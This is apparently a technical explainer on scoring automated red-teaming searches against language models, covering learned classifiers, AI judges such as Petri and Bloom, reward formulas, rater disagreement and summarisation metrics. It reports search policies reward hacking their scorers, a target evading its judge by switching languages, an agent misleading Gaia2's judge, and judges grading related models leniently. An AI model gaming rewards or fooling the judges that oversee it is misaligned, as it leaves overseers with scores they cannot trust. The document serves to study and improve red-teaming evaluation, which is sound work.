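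In practice, the scores are partly comparable across prompts. Ganguli and colleagues found that conversations with lower harmlessness scores tended to be the ones workers had rated as more successful attacks, though the match was imperfect. The network seems to learn some common scale even though the loss doesn't require one. A red team can also ask people to compare replies to different prompts, which would put those prompts' scores on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, under fairly broad assumptions, such comparisons also improve the quality of the annotations, because the two replies tend to differ more. But people may not find it easier to compare replies that are harmful in different ways, such as a racist joke and a false medical claim.

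Even among replies to the same prompt, a learned score can depend on irrelevant features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes cases in which rewording a reply without changing its meaning reverses the reward model's preference. A search that tries many wordings will probably find some of these cases.

### Building a classifier from scratch

Perez and colleagues used an offence classifier that relied on labels collected before their search began, from conversations with other chatbots. *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, by Casper, Lin and colleagues, starts with only a general idea of what a failure would be and builds the classifier from the target model's own outputs. Its main experiment looked for obviously false statements by GPT-3-text-davinci-002, a language model with 175 billion parameters.

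In the Explore step, the researchers sampled many outputs and selected a varied subset. They prompted GPT-3 for interesting facts and removed the 15% of sentences that looked least like factual claims. They then used another model to represent each sentence as a list of numbers, with similar sentences getting similar numbers. They grouped the sentences into clusters and drew equally from each, so that common kinds of sentence would not dominate the subset.

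In the Establish step, people labelled 20,000 of the sentences to create the CommonClaim dataset, and the researchers trained five classifiers on the labels. The labels record common knowledge, meaning what a typical adult would find accurate or inaccurate. While looking through the outputs, the researchers realised that "true" and "false" were not enough, so they added the label "neither" for opinions, vague statements and obscure facts. For example, "Rainforests are amazing places" is an opinion, and few people know whether US law defines the word "crayfish".

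The Exploit step used reinforcement learning to train a smaller language model, GPT-2-large, to write prompts that GPT-3 would complete with falsehoods. The reward combined the classifiers' confidence that the completion was false with a bonus for prompts that differed from others in the same batch. Without the bonus, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

Two people labelled each statement, and they gave the same label 60.5% of the time. In 27.7% of cases one chose "neither" and the other chose "true" or "false", and in 11.7% one chose "true" and the other "false". To pass a screening test, all of them had to give the researchers' answer to six statements, including "neither" for "Social media is harmful to society". Raters screened less strictly would probably agree less often.

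The researchers combined each statement's two labels into one category. If one person chose "neither", the other's "true" or "false" decided the category. If one chose "true" and the other "false", the statement counted as "neither". This gave 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither. The 11.7% of all statements with contradictory labels make up about two-thirds of the "neither" category. That category was meant for opinions and vague claims but consisted mostly of statements on which two people disagreed, which probably made it harder to learn.

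The classifiers learned the human labels poorly. On held-out statements, they correctly labelled 90% of the true ones, 44% of the false ones and 19% of the "neither" ones, where random guessing among the three labels would get 33%. Casper and colleagues say that accuracy matters less than whether the classifiers provide a suitable reward, and they test this by comparing these classifiers with ones trained on other labels.

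The main control used CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims labelled only "true" or "false". Another control used the CommonClaim statements with labels from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, which matched the human labels 54% of the time.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to elicit toxic text from a smaller model, GPT-2-xl, and used an existing toxicity classifier instead of human labellers. The classifier labelled 80,000 sentences, counting any with a toxicity probability of at least 0.1 as toxic. A new set of classifiers, trained on those labels, supplied the reward.

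| Source of the labels | Accuracy on false or toxic text | Outputs flagged before the search | Outputs flagged after the search | What the search found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (CommonClaim) | 44% | 30% | 74% | Political claims, often garbled |
| CREAK | 75% | 61% | 95% | Toxic or violent text, neither true nor false |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 63% | 17% | 76% | Toxic text or code-like nonsense |
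| Toxicity classifier | 76% | under 1% | 31% | Offensive statements about social groups |

All four searches succeeded according to their scorers. With the CREAK classifiers, however, the search had learned to produce toxic and nonsensical text that the classifiers reliably labelled false, which is reward hacking. The CREAK classifiers were trained only on factual claims and had to label any other text either true or false. They were still more accurate on held-out false statements than the CommonClaim classifiers, so accuracy on data like the training data is evidently a poor guide to how reliable a scorer will be in a search.

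Casper and colleagues credit the success of the CommonClaim search to labels on the target model's own outputs and to the extra category. But the search exploited classifiers trained on ChatGPT's labels for the same statements, with the same three categories. Those classifiers were right on 58% of the "neither" statements, compared with 19% for the classifiers trained on human labels. The remaining difference is the human labels, but each result comes from only about two runs of the search.

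It is also unclear how many of the CommonClaim completions were false, because the 74% comes from the same classifiers that supplied the reward. People called 22% of all the outputs from the Explore step false. If the classifiers correctly flagged 44% of those, as they did with held-back false statements, that would be about 10% of all outputs. They flagged 30%, so about two-thirds of the flagged outputs would be false alarms. The real share of false alarms is probably lower, because the classifiers had trained on many of these statements.

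The completions mostly concern Republicans, Democrats, Obama and Russia, and many are fragments, such as one about "President Donald Trudeau". Among the training statements labelled false, none mentioned Republicans and only one mentioned Democrats. The researchers conclude that the classifiers had generalised to political falsehoods. The search could instead have found a subject on which the classifiers had hardly any data and made confident mistakes. The completions alone don't show which explanation is right, but labelling a few hundred of them would have done so.

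The toxicity experiment has a better final count because it comes from the original toxicity classifier, which stood in for human judges, rather than from the classifiers trained to imitate it. The original classifier also judged 31% of the completions toxic, although its judgements may differ from people's.

### When a filter could replace the search

Casper and colleagues argue that red-teaming has little value when the red team already has a classifier for the failures. Developers could use the same classifier to remove bad text from the training data, or to block bad outputs before a user sees them. Red-teaming would then find only failures that the classifier already catches.

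The argument works well for harmful text that the classifier misses. If the classifier doesn't recognise some kind of insult, a filter that uses the classifier will let it through, and a search rewarded by the classifier will not be steered towards it. Finding it requires new human judgements, which the Explore and Establish steps provide.

False alarms do much more harm in a filter than in a search, because a red team can discard them afterwards, while a filter blocks acceptable outputs as people use the system. The CREAK classifiers would have blocked 61% of GPT-3's factual statements, and the CommonClaim classifiers 30%, even though people labelled only 22% false. Classifiers this inaccurate can still help a red team find candidates, but few developers would deploy them as filters.

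Ganguli and colleagues tested a filter on one version of their chatbot. They generated 16 replies each time, ranked them by a harmlessness score and showed the worker only the best two. Workers reported less success attacking this version than the others. However, the replies tended to be harmless because they were evasive, and some harmful ones still got through. Generating 16 replies also takes a lot of computation for every answer. Training the chatbot on the same score moved that computation into training, and at the largest size the trained chatbot scored about as well as the filtered one.

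A search can also help developers fix the cause of a failure. Perez and colleagues used the offensive replies they found to identify training examples to remove and changes to make to the chatbot's instructions. A filter would only have hidden those replies. For many domain metrics, no filter is possible because the labels exist only during testing. For example, developers can't filter out a classifier's wrong answers on new photographs, because those photographs have no labels.

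The argument also applies to *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. Once the researchers have a classifier trained on human labels, they could filter outputs with it and skip the Exploit step. The search in that step adds a test of the classifier. The CREAK classifiers looked acceptable on held-out data, and only a search showed how easily they could be fooled.

### The price of human labels

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that labour for the crowdworker study by Ganguli and colleagues cost at least \$60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples of human preference data, or roughly \$1.30 to \$1.55 each. Machine-written conversations with machine-made labels cost 1 to 2 cents each. But people in the human study wrote the attacks as well as judging the replies, whereas software writes the attacks in an automated search.

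The figures in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) are closer to the price of judgement alone. Fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. Each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost \$0.10 to \$0.70. At those rates, labelling the 2,400 attempts in one run of the guardrail search would cost \$240 to \$1,680 and take about a week. Labelling the half million questions that Perez and colleagues generated would cost \$50,000 to \$350,000 and take three to five years.

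When people supply rewards directly, delay may be a bigger obstacle than cost. A learned scorer may not need many labels if they are good. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that most of the improvement came from human effort on only a couple of percent of its final training data.

### Whose judgement becomes the reward

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attacks from 0 to 4, and compared their ratings with those of the workers who had carried out the attacks. Agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is agreement by chance. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the original attacker's ratings raised it to 0.55. A red team can therefore get more consistent judgements by asking only whether an attack succeeded, but it loses the graded reward that helps a search learn.

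Raters often disagree in systematic ways, and averaging their ratings doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings by members of the group that a text concerns with ratings by outsiders, and finds significant differences. Outsiders missed some harms that members recognised and saw harm in some texts that members considered benign. Disagreement was most common for texts about Black and LGBTQ+ people. In a red-teaming search, a scorer trained only on outsiders' ratings would miss some harmful texts and flag some benign ones.

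*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) measures how the choice of raters changes the verdict on generated images. In its simulations, a panel of five raters from one group and a panel of five from outside it rate each prompt-image pair, and each panel's average decides whether the pair is safe. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged for bias 24 to 28 pairs that the outside panels passed. Five raters is a realistic number for such evaluations, so the result for these images depends on who is on the panel.

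A search makes this loss worse. Suppose five people rate replies from 0 to 4. Two find one reply deeply offensive and give it 4, while the other three see nothing wrong and give it 0, so the average is 1.6. Another reply mildly annoys everyone and gets five ratings of 2. The search will favour the second reply and learn to avoid failures that badly affect a minority. Using the highest group average as the reward would still reward such failures, but with only one or two raters per group, a single careless rating could produce a false alarm.

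It is less clear which groups a red team should separate. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, as evidence that demographic factors systematically predict disagreement among raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) finds only a weak demographic signal in what appears to be the same data, despite low agreement among the 123 people who rated each conversation.

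Both findings could be right if groups disagree about particular conversations but are similarly strict overall. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) supports this reading. It trains a model on each group's majority vote and finds that the rules unique to a group apply mainly to conversations where that group disagrees with others. It does not claim that identity causes the difference. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reviews research that found people's moral values and rating habits predict their safety labels better than demographics do, but are expensive to collect.

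The wording of a question can affect ratings more than who answers it. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports ratings of how harmful images would be to the raters themselves and to other people. Every ethnic group's average was higher for harm to others, by 0.29 to 0.39. White raters, for example, averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others. The largest gap between groups on the question about themselves was 0.24. A red team therefore needs to record the exact question to know what its reward measures.

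Experts don't always agree either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* finds that experts judging the safety of mental-health advice disagreed because they worked from different professional frameworks. If therapists from one school consider a reply dangerous and those from another consider it good practice, averaging their ratings gives a middling score that reflects neither group's judgement.

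Nearly all raters share some errors. The people who labelled CommonClaim marked "Camels store water in twin bags called humps" as true, because the mistake is widespread. They were following instructions to judge claims by common knowledge. But a search rewarded by their labels would not target popular misconceptions, which may be the falsehoods most likely to deceive users.

### Harm to raters

People who label hateful or violent material can develop secondary trauma, burnout and post-traumatic stress disorder, according to research reviewed in *Locating Risk* (2025). Human red-teamers also have to imagine and write such material. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that little psychological research has examined how this affects them.

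Automated red-teaming spares people from writing test prompts, but it can make the replies worse for human reviewers to read. The reward that Perez and colleagues added made flagged replies more than ten times as common. A successful search returns a larger share of the worst outputs, which most need a human check.

Ganguli and colleagues let reviewers preview a conversation and skip it, kept in regular contact with them, and offered them a well-being survey after ten tasks. Reviewers reported mostly positive feelings, but the survey was optional and would have missed anyone who stopped before the tenth task. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends adapting protections developed for conflict photographers, who must also go back over disturbing scenes to document them.

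### Relabelling as the search moves

During a search, a learned scorer can end up scoring outputs very different from those that people labelled. The CommonClaim classifiers first scored GPT-3's answers to requests for interesting facts, but by the end of the search they were scoring fragments of political news, and people had labelled almost no text of that kind.

Leike and colleagues describe how programs trained to play Atari games with a frozen reward model learned to exploit it, so that the predicted reward rose while the actual game score collapsed. They recommend collecting feedback throughout training, so that people can correct the reward model where the program has begun to exploit it.

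*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies overoptimisation over repeated rounds of training. Each round collects comparisons of the current model's outputs, trains a new reward model on them, and then trains the language model to score highly on that reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The experiments use a larger reward model in place of human labellers, so they can't show how tired or inconsistent people would affect the process.

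A red team could follow the same pattern by periodically pausing the search, having people label a sample of its latest outputs, and retraining the scorer before continuing. If several classifiers supply the reward, as in the CommonClaim experiment, outputs they classify differently are good candidates for labelling. But classifiers trained on the same data can make the same mistake, so the sample should also include outputs that all of them classify as failures.

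This need not take many labels, since labelling 500 completions twice would have added 1,000 to the 40,000 behind CommonClaim. A random sample of that size would also have shown, to within about 4 percentage points, what share of completions people considered false. Part of each new sample should come from outputs with low rewards, where the missed failures are.

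## Rewards given by AI models

To use an AI judge, the red team describes the failure in words and gives a language model the description and the target model's output. A program then turns the language model's answer into a reward. When the search moves on to outputs unlike a learned scorer's training data, the AI judge needs only new instructions, not the new human labels that the learned scorer would need.

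This makes it practical to score every attempt in a long search. Padmakumar and colleagues trained their search policy on 36,220 prompts and got the best results on their training goals after three passes. Three passes produce about 109,000 attacks, even if the policy writes only one per prompt. Labelling these attacks would cost \$11,000 to \$76,000 and take between eight months and a year at the prices and speed of Skywork's human annotators.

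The method began as a way to train chatbots. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model compared pairs of replies using a written list of principles. Its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness in the data used to train a reward model. Other developers adopted the approach under the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Some later versions left out the reward model and had an AI judge score each output directly. A red-teaming search can also use an AI judge in this way.

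### Turning an answer into a reward

The simplest AI judge answers a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this reply insult the user?", and the reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the reward can instead be the probability of "yes". Two replies with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 would both get the answer "yes", but the second would earn a higher reward with this method. The judge can also grade the reply, for example from 0 to 10.

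Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *RedRFT*, a standard set of red-teaming programs, that a classifier's score can be used directly as the reward. A judge like GPT-4o writes a report instead, so the red team has to write a program to extract the score.

If the judge grades several qualities, the red team also has to decide how to combine them. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, had GPT-4.1 give each reply three grades from 0 to 10. The first, $a$, measures how well the reply matches the attacker's goal, $c$ measures how harmful it is, and $d$ how detailed. The reward is

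$$R = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200},$$

where dividing by 200 keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose the goal is a fake news story that would cause panic, and the target model gives one of the four replies below. The grades are invented for illustration.

| Reply | $a$ | $c$ | $d$ | Yes/no reward | Average grade ÷ 10 | $a(c+d)/200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long, vicious insult on another subject | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
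| A one-line false rumour | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| A long explanation of how false news spreads | 7 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| A complete and convincing false report | 9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The average ranks the insult above the rumour, because high grades for harm and detail make up for missing the goal. A search using this reward could drift towards whatever harmful text is easiest to get. Multiplying by $a$ prevents this.

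But the formula adds $c$ and $d$, so detail can make up for a lack of harm. The harmless explanation of how false news spreads, for example, earns a higher reward than the rumour. Bullwinkel and colleagues intended to reward replies that were on topic and either harmful or detailed. Multiplying all three grades and dividing by 1,000 would give the explanation 0, the insult 0.07, the rumour 0.10 and the full report 0.65, which is probably the order a red team would want.

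How much these differences matter depends on the learning algorithm. Bullwinkel and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the search policy makes several attempts at the same goal and learns from how they compare. Each attempt's advantage is

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a group contains only the first three replies in the table, the yes/no rewards are all 0 and the policy learns nothing. The multiplicative rewards differ, so they do train the policy, but they reinforce the harmless explanation most strongly.

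Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a judge's random errors. If eight attempts deserve the same grade but the judge's grades vary slightly by chance, the division makes these differences as large as real ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues ignore a group only when all its rewards are identical. The guardrail search also drops groups whose rewards are almost equal, which is safer with a noisy judge.

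Bullwinkel and colleagues also used fixed rules to correct their judge, GPT-4.1, which graded both the search policy's prompts and the target's replies. The policy often wrote the harmful answer itself instead of asking for it, so they set a prompt's grade to zero if it contained numbered lists, code blocks or other signs of an answer. In experiments that also trained the target to resist attacks, the target could have evaded the judge by switching languages, so they gave it no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request were non-Latin.

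Training with these rewards raised a 14-billion-parameter search policy's success rate on HarmBench's goals against GPT-4.1 from 60% to 91%, with up to five turns of conversation. HarmBench's own classifier, not the judge, determined which attempts succeeded.

GPT-4.1 was both the judge and the target model in this training, so it graded its own replies. The policy evidently learned something more general than how to exploit errors specific to GPT-4.1, since it also succeeded on 82% to 93% of goals against three models that it had not attacked in training, again according to HarmBench's classifier.

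### A rubric for each goal

Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same three grades for every harmful goal. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted a search policy that could pursue any goal a person might describe, including goals for which no detector exists. For each goal, they had the language model Qwen3-235B write a rubric of five yes-or-no questions about the target's reply, with "yes" always meaning that the failure had happened. A judge uses these questions to decide whether each attack succeeded.

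The rule for combining the five answers can matter as much as the questions. Suppose that, for each question, a judge wrongly answers "yes" for 3% of harmless replies, and that its errors are independent. If one "yes" is enough to count a reply as a failure, about 14% of harmless replies will be counted as failures. If all five answers must be "yes", and the judge answers "yes" 90% of the time when that is the correct answer, it will miss about 41% of real failures.

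The reward had three levels: −0.2 for an output from which the program could not extract an attack, 0 for a properly formatted attack that failed, and 1 for a successful attack. The small penalty trains the policy to use the right format before it has found any successful attacks. In earlier experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues had compared this scheme with rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1 and found no substantial difference. This is expected because they also used GRPO, which subtracts the group mean, so adding the same amount to every reward has no effect. The schemes then differ only in how much a successful attack adds to the reward for a properly formatted failure, which is five times what correct formatting adds in the first scheme and four times in the second.

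To choose a model for writing rubrics, the team had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-235B each write rubrics and use them to judge old outputs collected with garak. All three agreed with garak's detectors to a similar degree, and the team chose Qwen3-235B because its licence allows commercial use. The comparison did not measure agreement with people. A good rubric could also have made up for a weaker judge, since each model applied only its own rubrics.

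During training, the judge was either the small model Qwen3-8B or the target model itself. The target model generally worked better as a judge, but this could be because of its size rather than an ability to recognise its own failures. The targets were Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12b and Mixtral-8x22B. When Qwen3-8B was the target, both options were the same model, so the only comparisons between different judges were between Qwen3-8B and a larger model.

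### Success on goals left out of training

Most of the 15 training goals were kinds of offensive text, such as insults, threats and slurs, but a few were other kinds of output, such as Windows 10 product keys. The six held-out goals concerned code and included malware, control codes that change how a terminal behaves, and programs that import nonexistent packages. Padmakumar and colleagues chose them because the datasets behind ordinary safety classifiers contain few or no such cases.

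On the training goals, as scored by a larger AI judge, the policy that did best in validation succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the same model before training. On the held-out goals, as scored by garak's detectors, the trained policy succeeded 29% of the time and the untrained one 21%. Another policy, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 38%.

The improvement is 8 to 17 percentage points on the held-out goals, compared with 51 on the training goals. This may be partly because skill at eliciting insults doesn't fully transfer to eliciting malware. Three passes through the training prompts gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier, which suggests some overfitting. The scorer also changed from a judge to detectors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing the scorer from the effect of changing the goals. Using a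 judge on the held-out goals as well would have helped.

The detectors produced both false positives and false negatives. The malware detector checks only whether a reply contains code, so it counts harmless scripts as successes. It also missed some Python code and all code in languages it doesn't cover, such as PowerShell. On some goals, every policy scored 0% because the machine-written instructions had changed the goal. For example, one goal was to make the target leak personal data through an image's URL. The instructions often left out the image, so the policy pursued a related goal that the detector couldn't detect.

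These errors make 38% a poor estimate of how often the attacks caused real harm. The comparison with the untrained policy is more reliable because the same detectors scored both. Padmakumar and colleagues would have preferred human evaluation, but judging whether code is dangerous often takes a security expert.

### Does a judge prevent reward hacking?

Before using rubrics, Padmakumar and colleagues trained separate policies, each on a single goal, with a garak detector supplying the reward. The malware policy learned to generate requests for a "script for security purposes". This vague request usually produced some code, which was enough to satisfy the detector. Policies also learned to repeat an example from their instructions when the reward did not discourage it.

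They found no significant examples of reward hacking when they used many goals and AI judges, and they suggest that detailed instructions and varied judge rewards kept the policy from settling on a way to exploit the reward. The attacks were also more complex and gave the target more specific instructions.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. It comes from reading samples of attacks, without reported counts of reward hacking for either method. The second method also changed the number of goals and the instructions, so its advantage may have little to do with the judge. The training goals differed too. The clearest case of reward hacking involved malware, but malware was a held-out goal in the second experiment, so the policy trained there never received a reward for it. A fair test would train two policies on the same goals with the same instructions and change only the scorer.

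Reward hacking may also be harder to notice when a language model is the judge. Anyone can see that a request for an unspecified script isn't much of an attack. But a policy that exploits the judge's errors would produce replies that look like failures to the judge, and some may also look like failures to a person reading quickly.

The malware case does support the narrower conclusion that rewarding a policy for eliciting any code trains it to request any code. A rubric that scores what the code does would at least reduce the reward for this trick. But judges can be tricked too, since one agent learned to mislead Gaia2's judge.

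### How closely judges agree with people

Agreement between a judge and garak's detectors doesn't show whether people would accept the judge's decisions. Two open-source tools from researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators provide better evidence. In both, one AI model talks to a target model to try to draw out bad behaviour, and a judge grades the transcript from 1 to 10. *Petri* (Anthropic, 2025) searches broadly for unexpected problems, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Anthropic has since integrated the two tools and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI.

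Gupta and colleagues hand-graded 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 AI models judge the same transcripts. They compared the grades using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two graders put the transcripts in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation with the human grades, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

These results are good, but they come from only 40 transcripts, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.86 runs from 0.75 to 0.93. Three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to show which behaviours the judge grades badly. Gupta and colleagues had also refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes that these two Claude models made, which probably helped the two models score highest. Gupta and colleagues consider most of the other models acceptable, but not o4-mini or OSS 120b without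 much more guidance.

A judge's grades can correlate highly with a person's even if one is stricter than the other. If a judge gave every transcript two points more than a person did, the correlation would be 1. But Bloom counts a behaviour as present when the grade is at least 7, so it would wrongly count the behaviour as present in every transcript that the person graded 5 or 6.

To check for this, Gupta and colleagues sorted the grades into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the human graders agreed most often on low and high grades. The researchers found no systematic error in the few cases where one gave a low grade and the other a high one. Some of those transcripts were full of technical jargon, and others showed borderline behaviour that people could reasonably interpret in different ways.

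Weaker agreement in the middle of the scale has little effect on a count of severe failures, but it matters more for a search that learns from graded rewards.

Testing a judge on models with known faults requires no human grades. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours, one at a time, and hid the instructions from the judge. Bloom's scores clearly separated nine of the ten altered models from the same models without the instructions. The exception was self-promotion, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often, so the judge had been right. The test covers the whole tool, including the judge. It is fairly easy to pass, since a model told to behave oddly will usually do so more obviously than one with a rare and subtle fault.

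Neither tool trains a model on its judge's scores, so all these figures describe judges whose scores no search is optimizing. Agreement with people could be considerably worse at the end of a search for high scores.

### Strict judges and lenient judges

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had 16 models grade 2,904 records of coding agents at work. The failures in these records included exposed passwords and unwanted deletions. Although all the models received written rubrics for severity, some were systematically stricter than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give higher severity scores, while Claude Sonnet and Opus gave lower ones.

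A constant difference in strictness between judges changes the attack success rate but may hardly affect training. If the grade is itself the reward and a judge adds one point to every grade, GRPO removes the extra point when it subtracts the group mean. If the reward formula multiplies grades together, an extra point on one grade changes the reward by an amount that depends on the other grades, so it may not cancel out. Strictness also matters when the reward is compared with a fixed threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, end a conversation early when the reward exceeds 0.9, so with a lenient judge some attacks would end before they had fully succeeded.

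The usual remedy is to have people grade a small set of outputs and then adjust the judge's threshold until its decisions match theirs. Anthropic recommends this calibration before any large run with Petri. It can correct a constant difference between the judge's grades and people's, but not a judge that is strict about some failures and lenient about others. It also doesn't help much when a judge uses only the ends of the scale. In the Petri experiments, o4-mini tended to grade transcripts either 1 or 10, so its scores were close to yes-or-no answers.

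### Leniency towards related models

A judge may be more lenient towards models from its own developer. To test for this, Anthropic used five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges. The same five also took turns conducting the conversations. Each target model took part in 555 conversations, and all five judges graded every conversation, for a total of 2,775 grades per target model.

GPT-5 graded three OpenAI models, including itself, as less misaligned than the other judges did. Its grades for other developers' models were closer to those of the other judges. Anthropic calls this slight evidence of bias, which seems right. Without human grades, we can't tell whether GPT-5 was too lenient or the other judges were too strict with OpenAI's models.

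If the bias is real, a search that uses the target model as its own judge will miss some failures, and a separate final count won't reveal them. Bullwinkel et al. and Padmakumar et al. both used the target model as its own judge in some of their training.

Choosing a judge from another developer avoids the problem without requiring more judgements. Anthropic instead averaged the grades of all five judges, so if one judge grades a target two points too low, the average falls by only 0.4 points. Averaging requires five times as many judgements as using one judge, which is more practical in a final evaluation than in training.

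### Length, order and the wording of rubrics

Judges can mistake a longer reply for a better or more serious one. The formula that Bullwinkel and colleagues use can reward this error because it includes a grade for detail, $d$. A reply with grades of $a=8$, $c=4$ and $d=5$ earns 0.36. If padding raises $d$ to 8, the reward rises to 0.48, although the reply is no more harmful. Their training limited the target's replies to 500 tokens (word fragments), which also limits padding. Narrow yes-or-no questions probably leave less room for this error than a general grade.

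A judge that compares two replies may also favour one because it comes first or last. The red team can ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and treat the pair as a tie if the answer changes. This doubles the number of judgements and gives no preference for tied pairs. Position matters less in the searches by Bullwinkel and colleagues and by Padmakumar and colleagues, because their judges grade one reply at a time.

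The wording of a rubric has less predictable effects. Anthropic found that Petri's judges occasionally marked a transcript as misaligned even when the rubric explicitly excluded the behaviour. Adding "distractor" categories, such as "disappointing behaviour", sometimes reduced these errors. A judge could then record a concern there without raising the misalignment score. Only the misalignment score would go into the reward, so adding these categories has little downside.

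Petri's judge also has to quote the relevant passages before it explains its grades. Anthropic reports that this made the judge much less likely to invent details about the transcript. A reviewer can check the quotations quickly, which is useful when a transcript has tens of thousands of tokens. Anthropic observed the benefits of both remedies informally and did not measure how many errors they prevented.

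### Judges that change their minds

The same judge can give the same transcript different grades. When Gupta and colleagues had several models grade 50 transcripts five times each, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its grade, while GPT-5's grades varied much more. In Anthropic's preliminary experiments with Petri, two sets of grades from the same judge typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85.

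Anthropic argues that some variation in a judge's grades is useful in exploratory work, because a judge that always makes the same error will overlook the same kind of transcript every time. This makes sense when people read the highest-graded transcripts afterwards. In a search, the variation also produces false alarms. If eight attempts all deserve a 5 and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the eight grades will be about 6.4 on average, and GRPO will reinforce that attempt although it is no better than the others. GPT-5's grades varied most on transcripts with high average grades, which are the ones a successful search produces.

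Averaging several grades for each output reduces random error. If a judge grades the same outputs twice and the two sets of grades have a correlation of 0.8, averages of four grades would have a correlation of about 0.94, assuming independent errors. A red team can save money by asking for extra grades only when the first is high or close to the threshold. But averaging can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Claude Sonnet 4's grades were almost perfectly consistent, but that doesn't mean they were right, and a different model was the most accurate judge in the comparison with human graders.

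## Summarisation: word overlap, human preference and AI judgement

Two good summaries of the same article may share few words, so a red team has no single right answer to check a summary against. The team can measure how much the summary's wording overlaps with that of a summary written by a person, train a reward model on people's preferences, or have an AI model compare the summary with the article.

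A summary can leave out something important, add a claim that the source contradicts or doesn't contain, or be complete and true but badly written. Each scorer detects some of these failures better than others.

### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU measures n-gram precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference text. It usually combines the precisions for sequences of one to four words:

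$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\big(1,\ e^{\,1-r/c}\big),$$

where $p_n$ is the precision for sequences of $n$ words, $r$ is the length of the reference and $c$ is the length of the output. BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a summary consisting of one phrase from the reference would get a perfect score.

Suppose the reference is "The council approved the new bridge on Monday after a long debate", and a target model writes one of these two summaries:

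| Summary | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council rejected the new bridge on Monday after a long debate | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 6/9 | 0.77 |
| Following lengthy discussion, councillors voted on Monday to build the bridge | 4/11 | 1/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0 |

The false summary scores 0.77, while the true one scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Many programs add a small amount to avoid zeros, but the false summary would still score higher. A search with a reward of 1 − BLEU would get 0.23 for the false summary and 1 for the true one.

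*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of similar measures for summaries. They emphasise recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains, so omissions affect their scores more directly. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. ROUGE-1 recall is 0.92 for the false summary and 0.33 for the true one, so ROUGE-1, like BLEU, scores the false summary higher.

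Later metrics try to match meanings. BERTScore pairs words using numerical representations from a language model, so "debate" and "discussion" count as similar. But "approved" and "rejected" appear in similar contexts, so their representations may be similar too.

### Agreement with human ratings

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts rate 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers ranked the models by these ratings and by each automatic metric, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

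| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore (precision and recall combined) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Length of the summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Average length of passages copied from the article | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

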